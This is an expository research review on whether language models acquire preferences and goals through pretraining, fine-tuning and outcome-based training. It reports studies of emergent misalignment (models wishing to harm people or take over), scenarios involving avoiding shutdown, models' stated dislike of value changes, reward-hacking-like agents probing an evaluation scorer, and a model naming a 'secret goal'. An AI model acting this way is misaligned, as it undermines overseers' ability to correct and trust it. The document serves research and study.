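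In practice, a model needs an occasional success to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 0.16% chance of solving it at least once in 16. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the stalling of ordinary training at the edge of a model's ability to this lack of successes, and argues that a curriculum, or planned order of problems, can take a model past that point. Practice on easier problems could raise the success rate on a harder one enough for training to begin there. The formula for π* treats each prompt separately, so it does not describe such transfer. Training could therefore both improve the odds on every practised problem and produce new abilities on others.

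### Staying close without a penalty

Training a model on its own output may keep it near the base model without any penalty. In Huang and colleagues' ideal case, such training leads to the base model filtered to its correct answers, which Dymetman shows to be the closest distribution to the base model that is always correct. Supervised fine-tuning has no such tendency, because the solutions don't come from the model. If a base model is right 10% of the time, the filtered model has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from it. If supervised training makes the model always write a textbook solution that the base model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

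Lambert discusses the related finding that reinforcement learning makes models forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. He notes that we might expect the reverse, because supervised training, like GDC, penalizes a model most for leaving out texts that the target contains. He explains the finding by treating old knowledge and a new task as separate peaks in the model's distribution. In this picture, supervised training stretches the distribution to cover the new examples, which takes probability from the old peak, while reinforcement learning can shift the new task's peak without changing the old one.

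Other evidence supports the opposite conclusion. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that models trained on checked answers often lose skills they had before, and recommends replacing the usual KL penalty with other measures of divergence. Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, which drops the penalty, using the same base model and problems. The model solved at least as many problems as before on all six tests after supervised training, but fewer on four of them after DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41% of problems with one attempt and the supervised model 36%, but with 256 attempts the DAPO model solved 55% and the supervised model 67%.

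A small KL divergence from the base model does not rule out such losses. If a model stops writing a kind of solution that made up a tenth of its correct answers, and spreads that probability proportionally over the others, the divergence rises by about 0.1. On problems it could solve only with that kind of solution, the model goes from occasional success to none.

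## Whether a base model's expectations act as preferences, 2023 to 2026

A fine-tuned model gets most of its knowledge of text from its base model. If the base model's expectations already acted as preferences, fine-tuning would only modify preferences that pretraining had created.

Alec Tschantz made the strongest claim of this kind in a comment on Kulveit and rosehadshar's 2023 post. Active inference usually describes an agent's desires as a distribution over observations, and a language model already has a distribution over texts. On this reading, a model that observes "The cat sat on" wants to observe "the mat" and acts on the world by writing those words.

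Tschantz's main example is a model that writes histories of human tool use while an outside process occasionally inserts improbable words. After each interruption the model steers back toward probable text, much as a thermostat corrects for an open window. But if the inserted words follow a pattern, such as all being related to bronze, Tschantz expects the model to start describing the Bronze Age. Unlike a thermostat, which keeps the same target however cold the room gets, the model would then be treating the words as evidence about which document it is in, as a predictor would.

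Kulveit's own view is weaker. He told Filan that a base model has no real equivalent of a fixed prior. He also noted that many language models assume they are ChatGPT, because so much online text about chatbots is about ChatGPT. That expectation shapes what the models write about themselves, but it is no reason to think they want to be ChatGPT.

### Telling a preference from an expectation

Contrary evidence should change an expectation but not a preference, and a preference should lead to action that brings about the preferred outcome. A base model's return to probable text is weak evidence of a preference by either test, because the model continues every document with probable words and switches topics as soon as the preceding text makes another topic more likely.

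Tschantz points out that a model can also affect its input indirectly, by asking a question that leads the user to supply the text it expects. This suggests a stricter test. A pure predictor would ask such questions about as often as the people in its training text do, whereas a model that preferred a particular answer would ask more often when asking made that answer more likely.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe an experiment at Anthropic that tested whether preferences distort a model's expectations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose a task. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

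The researchers made 50 versions by pairing each of five tasks that the model tends to choose with each of five that it tends to reject, then swapping heads and tails for each pair. The fine-tuned model gave much higher probabilities to the tosses that led to its preferred tasks. Its base model typically stayed near 50%, the correct probability for a fair coin.

This is the best direct evidence against the strong claim, though it covers only one base model. It also uses preferences measured in the fine-tuned model, so the base model could have others that the tasks didn't test. The fine-tuned model's bias resembles the wishful thinking that Kulveit says active inference predicts, but it could also have arisen because fine-tuning taught the model to expect stories to turn out the way its assistant character would like.

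### A stock of characters

Pretraining could shape later preferences without giving the base model any of its own. According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, a network learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This view develops janus's simulator view and is close to Hubinger and colleagues' idea that fine-tuning selects a condition for the model's predictions. The persona selection model's central prediction is that training a model to give a certain reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

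Some odd behavior fits this account. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and fine-tuning seems unlikely to have rewarded that goal. In another case, a Claude model running a vending business promised to deliver a customer's order in person and claimed to be wearing a blazer and tie.

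Evidence from network activations also suggests that fine-tuning reuses representations learned in pretraining. A persona vector is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied four traits in OLMo-3, an open model, and found their vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. Fine-tuning changed how strongly the traits showed, mostly at the DPO stage, but did not erase the directions.

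*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view in which fine-tuning assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers rather than from a single character, and warns that an Assistant formed this way may have values that nobody intended.

### Bad code as evidence about its author

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests made it express wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of the answers to 48 preregistered questions. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

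Marks and colleagues explain this as inference about a character. Someone who slips security holes into a program is more likely than most people to be malicious, and a malicious person behaves badly in other situations too.

Such an inference could change a model's expectations substantially. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives a malicious assistant a prior probability of 0.02, and the training data is 100 times as likely to come from a malicious assistant as from a well-meaning one. The weights are 0.02 × 100 = 2 for the malicious assistant and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 for the well-meaning one, so the probability that the assistant is malicious rises to 2/2.98, or about 0.67.

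Suppose instead that each prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. A well-meaning assistant would also comply, so the data is about equally likely under both characters and the probability stays near 0.02. Training a model with such prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, does prevent the broad misalignment. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

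The same reasoning applies to a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the late 1870s and 1880s. The archaic names are evidence that the speaker lives in the nineteenth century.

Experiments on the networks' activations support part of this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a group of directions present before the harmful training. Removing them from the activations throughout that training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without that training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

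The same paper reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. This would make sense if the model were inferring the character of whoever wrote the data. Bad medical advice might come from someone who knows little medicine, but bad advice on medicine, money and sport suggests a more general fault in the writer.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four openly available models before and after harmful training. The training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Adjusting single features could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal.

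### Where the inference goes wrong

The Bayesian account explains the direction of these changes better than their size. Exact updating on 1,000 independent examples, each only 1% more likely to come from a malicious character than from a non-malicious one, would raise the probability of a malicious character from 0.02 to 0.998. Yet Betley and colleagues' models still answered most questions normally. A defender could reply that malicious people usually behave normally too, or that other explanations of the code receive much of the probability. But with so many adjustable assumptions, the account can fit almost any rate of misalignment after the fact.

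Fine-tuning can also shift a model toward a character that the training data doesn't best support. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made a model more prone to evil. Incompetence explains invalid solutions much better than malice does, so a sensible reader would mostly infer that a poor mathematician wrote them.

Two experiments that trained models on text other than the Assistant's own replies are hard to reconcile. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written documents with harmful content did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers based on the same content did. This difference makes sense if only the Assistant's own replies are evidence about the Assistant. However, *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on third-person stories about human characters,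 and the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant. The stories contained no direct evidence about the Assistant, so the transfer may come from overlap in how the network represents similar characters. A Bayesian could describe this overlap as a prior belief that similar characters share traits, but would then have to explain why the documents had so little effect.

Inoculation prompting also works less well than the school-play comparison suggests. *Knowingly Wrong* cites a 2026 study in which inoculation, dilution with harmless data and later harmless training all hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but the misbehavior remained on prompts that resembled the original training. If the inoculation prompts had removed all evidence of malice, no misbehavior should have remained. The network seems to have learned to behave badly in a particular context, which is more like a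 habit than a conclusion about a character.

Marks and colleagues consider the claim that fine-tuning is exactly conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence, partly because of the coin-toss results. Fine-tuned networks also contain some features that their base models lack, though these made up under 1% of the features in one study.

### Changing the descriptions of AI in pretraining

If the Assistant draws on characters from pretraining, different descriptions of AI in the training text should produce a different Assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI by replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two learned from ordinary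 text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these scenarios, and the researchers held back the rest.

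| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of AI behaving well worked better than removing discussion of AI. The added documents often showed an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered training data contained hardly any examples of AI in such situations. Adding examples of AI behaving badly had only a small effect, which did not extend to the held-out scenarios.

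Tice and colleagues describe these scores as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, so the scores show expectations about a character. The test gives no evidence that the base model would make the same choices if the prompt described someone else.

Fine-tuning turns that character into the one users meet. All four models had the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 comparisons. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The safety examples in fine-tuning mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, with little about shutdown or power. A Bayesian would expect the prior to survive when the new evidence has so little bearing on the question.

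Other results fit Bayes' rule poorly. A posterior doesn't depend on the order in which evidence arrives, but the timing of the synthetic documents mattered. When a small number were added in the last 1% of base training, the fine-tuned model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time. About ten times as many, spread throughout training, reduced this only slightly further, to 13.2%. After fine-tuning, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

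The added documents also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment. If good examples cut the prior probability of a malicious assistant from 0.02 to 0.002, the insecure code in the earlier calculation would raise it to only 0.17 instead of 0.67, so we would expect at least partial protection.

The experiment is nevertheless the strongest evidence that pretraining shapes what a fine-tuned model favors, because the researchers changed only the training text. But they trained each model only once, and measured choices between two written options. They also generated around 2,800 documents of each kind for every covered scenario, which is close to teaching the answers. The held-back scenarios only partly address that worry, because they cover the same kinds of risk.

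### When stances enter

Fine-tuning can quickly replace a base model's initial stance on political questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with three to eight billion parameters through fine-tuning. At regular intervals they sampled five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as stopping immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

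Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, which depended heavily on the dataset. With WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 and that of a supportive one by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach political views, but 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive, which explains the difference.

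Preference training on popular comparison data then changed little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected replies in such data usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style. On climate change, however, supportive answers rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO, a method related to DPO that has no reference model.

To test the effect of stronger evidence, Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing reply, and marked the supportive reply as preferred. On immigration, PPO left the smaller Llama model's support unchanged, while DPO raised it by 0.53. The researchers attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty, and a smaller β did allow larger changes. But PPO and DPO have the same optimum if they use the same β and learn the same reward. The gap must therefore come from differences in β or the learned reward, or from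 training that stopped before reaching the optimum.

The study shows that a modest amount of new text almost immediately overrides a base model's expectation about how to answer a political question, so the expectation doesn't behave like a fixed prior. The study doesn't cover how stances form in pretraining. Fine-tuning can also push models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested choices between respecting a cultural norm and allowing a personal preference. Fine-tuning made Llama much more likely to allow the preference, and made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to respect the norm.

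Pretraining can also influence the result through the reward. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama favored words about agency, such as personal achievement, while those built on Gemma favored words about communion, or connection with others. The researchers found the same difference in the underlying base models, partly by treating the log ratio of their probabilities as an implicit reward. A developer who trains a Llama model against a Llama-based reward model may therefore count the same expectation twice, once in π0 and again in r.

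### Consistent choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large language models have value systems of their own. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They put each pair in both orders, sampled the answers repeatedly, and fitted a score to every outcome with a relative of the Bradley–Terry model:

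probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fit such scores better. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option over 60% of the time.

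More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this similarity may come from overlapping pretraining data. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own well-being was worth more than that of a middle-class American.

Consistency shows that a model ranks outcomes on a stable scale, but that scale doesn't have to measure desire. A model asked which of two animals is heavier will also produce very few cycles, and a model that predicts a character's choices will be consistent if the character is.

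Such choices might depend on how the questions are worded. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions, relabeling the options and placing the questions inside long software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated across these variations. However, every variation kept the forced choice between two outcomes, and a larger change can matter more. The researchers acknowledge that a model may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked directly.

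Averaging over the two orders can also hide instability. Suppose a model picks an outcome 99% of the time when it comes first and 10% of the time when it comes second. The average is 54.5%, which looks like near-indifference, even though the outcome's position almost entirely determines each answer.

This problem is severe for base models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested three of them on multiple-choice questions about values, and each picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. The researchers concluded that these answers could not count as preferences, because the models had not learned the answer format. GPT-4o had learned the format, but fine-tuning had also taught it other things, so its consistent choices can't show that the preferences existed before fine-tuning.

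Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models gave lower ratings to reversals of their stronger preferences, which the researchers interpret as the models being less willing to have their values changed. The researchers say this stated dislike of change does not show that current models actively resist it. In a separate experiment, they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 choices by a simulated assembly of American citizens. Two passes through the data reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios the training had not covered.

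## Whether fine-tuned models that act have goals, 2025 and 2026

A model's actions are better evidence of its goals than its answers to a questionnaire, because a model that says it prefers a kayak to a parrot may never do anything to get a kayak. Developers now connect language models to tools such as search engines and command lines, let them work through many steps, and train them on whether they complete the task.

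### When the world supplies part of the text

Suppose a model has to repair a server. It writes a command, a program runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. The finished record mixes the model's words with the server's responses, so its probability is a product:

probability of the record = probabilities of the model's words × probabilities of the server's responses

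As in Levine's remedy for assuming good luck, training changes only how the model writes, and the KL penalty applies only to the model's words.

The base model restarts the server immediately 80% of the time and reads the error log first 20% of the time. Restarting immediately fixes the problem in 50% of cases, and reading the log first leads to a fix in 90%. The reward is 1 for a working server and 0 otherwise.

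| Rule | Reads the log first | Server works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 20% | 58% |
| Base model conditioned on success | 31% | 62% |
| Best penalized policy, β = 0.1 | 93% | 87% |
| Best penalized policy, β = 0.01 | almost 100% | 90% |

If we learn that someone fixed a server, they most likely restarted it, because restarts are so common. Conditioning on success therefore changes the base model's behavior only a little. The penalized objective multiplies the odds of reading the log by exp(0.4/β), where 0.4 is the difference in success rates, and this factor grows without limit as β shrinks. A small β therefore moves the policy further from the base model conditioned on success, whereas it brings the target closer when the task is a mathematics answer that a program can check.

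This makes it harder to describe the trained model as the base model's prediction of a successful attempt. The trained model may still be predicting a different character, such as an expert who nearly always reads the log. But the training signal that picks out this expert comes from trying both actions on real servers, not from anything people wrote.

The reward also no longer depends on wording. The same command can receive a reward of 1 on one server and 0 on another, and a confident tone adds no reward unless it affects the result. The model's input includes the results of its actions and often the reasons success varies. Training could therefore give the model a preference over outcomes, though it might still produce only a habit of responding to that information.

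*The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) describes a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton to take this much further, with agents that learn from continuous streams of their own experience and are rewarded by signals in the world instead of human judgments. Somebody still has to choose those signals. A model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests might acquire the goal of writing working code, of passing tests, or of getting a high score by any method the testing program accepts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR, reports that OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 seemed mainly motivated by finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Training on checked results could favor such behavior either as a goal or as a routine that has often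 earned reward.

### Three tests of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we treat a system as an agent if it is useful to predict its behavior by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them. He called this the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program does well to assume that it wants to win, even without knowing anything about its code. The test is easy to apply, but the answer depends partly on the observer, because a programmer who could follow every calculation would have less use for the assumption.

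*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In one example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, and it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse knows this, it goes left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat would not adapt either if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, and would keep switching the heater on in the cold.

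Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. They likewise treat reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the network it produces, because the network's parameters no longer change. This division is harder to apply to language models, because a network with fixed parameters may act differently when a user describes a change in the prompt or when the model finds out about it from the results of its commands. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when suitably informed.

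The same test can show what a system is trying to influence. Kenton and colleagues consider a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks predicted by a model of its users. If developers built that model from past clicks, a change in how users respond to recommendations would change the predictions, and so the recommendations. The system therefore influences users in a goal-directed way, even though it never optimizes their actual clicks. RLHF's reward model is similarly built from raters' choices, so by this test RLHF as a process aims at the effect that text has on raters, whether or not the finished network does.

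A third test comes from active inference. *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for an agent. Its actions must be based on its own beliefs and desires (intentionality), they must follow sensibly from its understanding of the world (rationality), and an observer must be able to trace them back to those internal states (explainability). An active inference agent meets these requirements by construction because it stores its beliefs and preferred observations separately and uses both to score its plans.

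Wilson and colleagues, who include Friston, illustrate this with a simulated T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and the two arrangements are equally likely. On the first of its two moves, the agent can enter either arm, where it then stays, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. It plans only one step ahead, but it still visits the cue first because the cue provides one bit of information.

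They measure the agent's control with a quantity called empowerment:

empowerment = the largest possible mutual information between the next action and the next observation

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another. If each of an agent's four actions reliably leads to a different observation, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

| Position in the maze | Actions with different results | Empowerment |
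| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 2, because the arms look alike in advance | 1 bit |
| Inside an arm | 1, because every action gives the same observation | 0 bits |
| After seeing the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits |

Wilson and colleagues interpret these values as intermediate, low and high agency. But the formula covers every way of choosing actions, so the agent's preferences don't affect the result. An agent that chose at random would score just as high after seeing the cue, provided it had the same beliefs, while one that had just found the cheese would score zero. Empowerment therefore measures how much an agent could do, not what its goals would lead it to do. The researchers recognize this, and note that if a measure took preferences into account, an agent that loves cheese would always have zero empowerment, since it would only ever take one course of action.

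The result also depends on how researchers define an observation. A standard software version of the maze has 24 possible observations, and empowerment there is already at its maximum at the start, so the researchers designed a simpler maze. They didn't test a language model.

Their criteria are more useful than the metric, although the rationality criterion excludes very little. They say that an active inference agent is always rational given its model of the world, and that any odd behavior must come from mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions. An observer could therefore call almost any behavior rational, as Armstrong and Mindermann found when they tried to infer what people value.

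### Four kinds of model

We can apply the three tests to a base model, a model with a goal in its prompt, a model fine-tuned on single replies, and a tool-using model trained on outcomes. We inferred most of the entries below from how developers build these systems, because the papers that propose the tests did not apply them to all four.

| System | Is it useful to assume beliefs and desires? | Does it adapt if its actions have different effects? | Can we trace actions to beliefs and preferences? |
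| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | For characters in the text, but rarely for the network | No, except as part of predicting a character | It has predictions, but no clear preferences |
| Model with a goal in its prompt | Yes, while the prompt is there | Sometimes, if the text reveals the change | The prompt states the goal |
| Model fine-tuned on single replies | Yes, for its usual manner and refusals | Only as far as raters took effects into account | The same probabilities combine both |
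| Tool-using model trained on outcomes | Yes, often over many steps | Probably, for changes like those in training | Partly, from its reasoning and activations |

Even the process that trains a base model fails Kenton and colleagues' test. Pretraining uses a fixed collection of text, so the loss would be the same if readers reacted to the model's output in the opposite way. Reinforcement learning passes, because if the model's output had different effects, the rewards would differ and training would produce a different network.

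Passing a test for goals once is weak evidence that a model has goals of its own. A model prompted to play a salesperson may change its approach when a customer objects to the price, but on janus's simulator view the goal of making the sale belongs to the character, and a new prompt can replace it.

Outcome training could put a goal into the model's parameters, so that the goal no longer has to come from a prompt. To test whether the model has a goal rather than a habit, researchers could swap the effects of two commands mid-task, without telling the model, and see whether it switches commands. Training tasks often include failed commands, so a tool-using model may pass this test easily. A harder test would change something that had stayed constant throughout training.

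Psychologists also test whether a person is acting toward a goal or from habit by making the outcome less valuable, a method called instrumental devaluation. A goal-directed person stops working for something they no longer want, while a person acting from habit continues for a while. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to tell it halfway through the task that the user no longer needs the program.

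### How much of its ability a model uses

Failure at a task can mean that a model lacks a skill or that it doesn't apply a skill it has. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured goal-directedness relative to ability:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

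If two-block towers built at random average 15 cm, and a model measures well enough to build 17 cm towers but builds 16 cm ones, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its skill allows.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging nine readings of a 10 cm block cuts the typical error from 1 cm to about 0.33 cm.

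One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Another was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, first only as a plan and then by stacking them. In the stacking version, the simulation replaced 20% of actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. A final task combined measuring, planning and stacking. The researchers also tested each skill separately, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. They simulated how well a model would do if it used all its skills fully.

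Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they also appeared to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measurement. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several readings, but took no more. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, more than any block's true height, and the towers it built were not the best possible.

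GPT-4 and GPT-4o stacked blocks almost perfectly when that was the only task, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan. The researchers found that longer inputs didn't explain why models got worse at measuring. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar on a separate test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks fell down partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that goal-directedness is a property of the model more than of the task. However, all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers say that a well-established measure would need hundreds of tasks in dozens of areas.

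A low score doesn't mean a model has no goals. The researchers measured only commitment to the goal in the prompt, and developers may have trained the models to keep replies short or finish quickly. Taking one reading per block would serve that aim. The models also date from early 2025, before much of the recent training on long tasks, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

A newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), combines tests of behavior with probes, small programs that try to read specific information from a network's activations. The agent coped well when researchers changed the environment without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal. Harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behavior. Its response to these cues suggests that some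 of its behavior depended on learned associations with goal-like objects. Probes can help show whether the network represents the real goal, but the network doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read to choose its actions.

### What competence proves

An agent that reliably completes long tasks must have learned how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They consider environments that have finitely many states and fixed dynamics, and that the agent can observe fully. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching several states in order or choosing between two sequences, and returns an action. They assume only that the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for every goal with up to n steps.

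The agent's choices then determine an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error of this estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 if the agent can handle goals with 51 steps, and at most 0.03 if it can handle goals with 501 steps. At 501 steps, even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate would reveal P to within 0.1.

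The proof gets this information by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot that will push a sticky door 100 times can choose to aim for "it opens at most 40 times" or "it opens more than 40 times". Its choice shows which it treats as more likely. By changing the number 40 and seeing where the choice switches, we learn roughly how often the door opens, without the robot having to state a probability.

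Richens and colleagues also prove that even a perfect agent need not reveal anything about the dynamics if it optimizes only the immediate result of its next action. If we treat a whole reply as one action with an immediate score, as in ordinary RLHF, the theorem gives no reason to expect a world model. A language model may still have one from pretraining, because text depends on the world it describes. The theorem does suggest that a tool-using model must have a world model if it succeeds at many different long tasks.

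The researchers also tested the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Real tool use involves hidden information, such as the contents of a file the model hasn't opened, and the 2025 proof does not cover this. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to such cases. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

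The theorem also doesn't show that an agent has goals of its own, because the experimenter supplies the goal each time. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two familiar procedures. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find a goal. Their method uses a policy and a goal to find a world model. This suggests that researchers could study unprompted goals by giving an agent known goals to extract its world model, then observing what it does without instructions and using the model to infer what it favors. They would still need assumptions about how well the agent plans, and would have to observe it in several environments, since its behavior in one environment is usually consistent with many rewards.

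### Closing the action loop

A world model combined with feedback is what Kulveit expects to turn predictors into agents. *Predictive Minds* argued in 2023 that language models already act, because people publish their output, follow their plans and feed their text into other software. What they mostly lacked was a way to perceive the effects of those actions. The paper described three ways in which developers might connect a model's actions after release to its later training, listed from the loosest connection to the tightest:

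- the next model learns from web pages that contain its predecessor's output
- developers fine-tune later versions on users' conversations with earlier ones
- the model learns continuously from its own output and users' responses

Kulveit told Filan that "the pure predictive state is unstable", and that a system becomes more like an agent as more information flows around the loop. He also expects it to develop a better model of itself. Someone who could see a building only through hundreds of security cameras might struggle to work out which figure on the screens was them, and the quickest way to find out would be to wave and see which figure waved.

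Filan asked whether the loop wasn't already closed, since every word a model writes becomes part of its input. Kulveit agreed that it is closed while the model is running, but compared this to a short-term memory that is never stored. He thought a model trained mainly on recorded text might find it hard to learn about cause and effect properly later. Everitt and colleagues had a problem of this kind in early 2025 when they tried to include models that reason at length. These models often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult.

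Tool-using models now receive real results at each step, so they close the loop between action and observation within a task. Training on outcomes also closes it during learning, because the results of an action change the network's parameters. *Predictive Minds* counted web search and RLHF as minimal versions of this loop, and long tasks with tools extend both. After a model is released, its actions can normally affect training only for later versions, through published text or conversations that developers collect.

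The paper's boldest prediction is that closing the loop would make a model change the world to match its predictions even if it were trained only to predict. The argument for this seems incomplete, because the world can move toward a model's predictions without the model aiming for that. Suppose a chatbot recommends blue paint 60% of the time, and undecided customers follow its advice, so that 65% of the paint discussed online the next year is blue. A new model trained on that text then recommends blue 65% of the time, though both models only copied their data.

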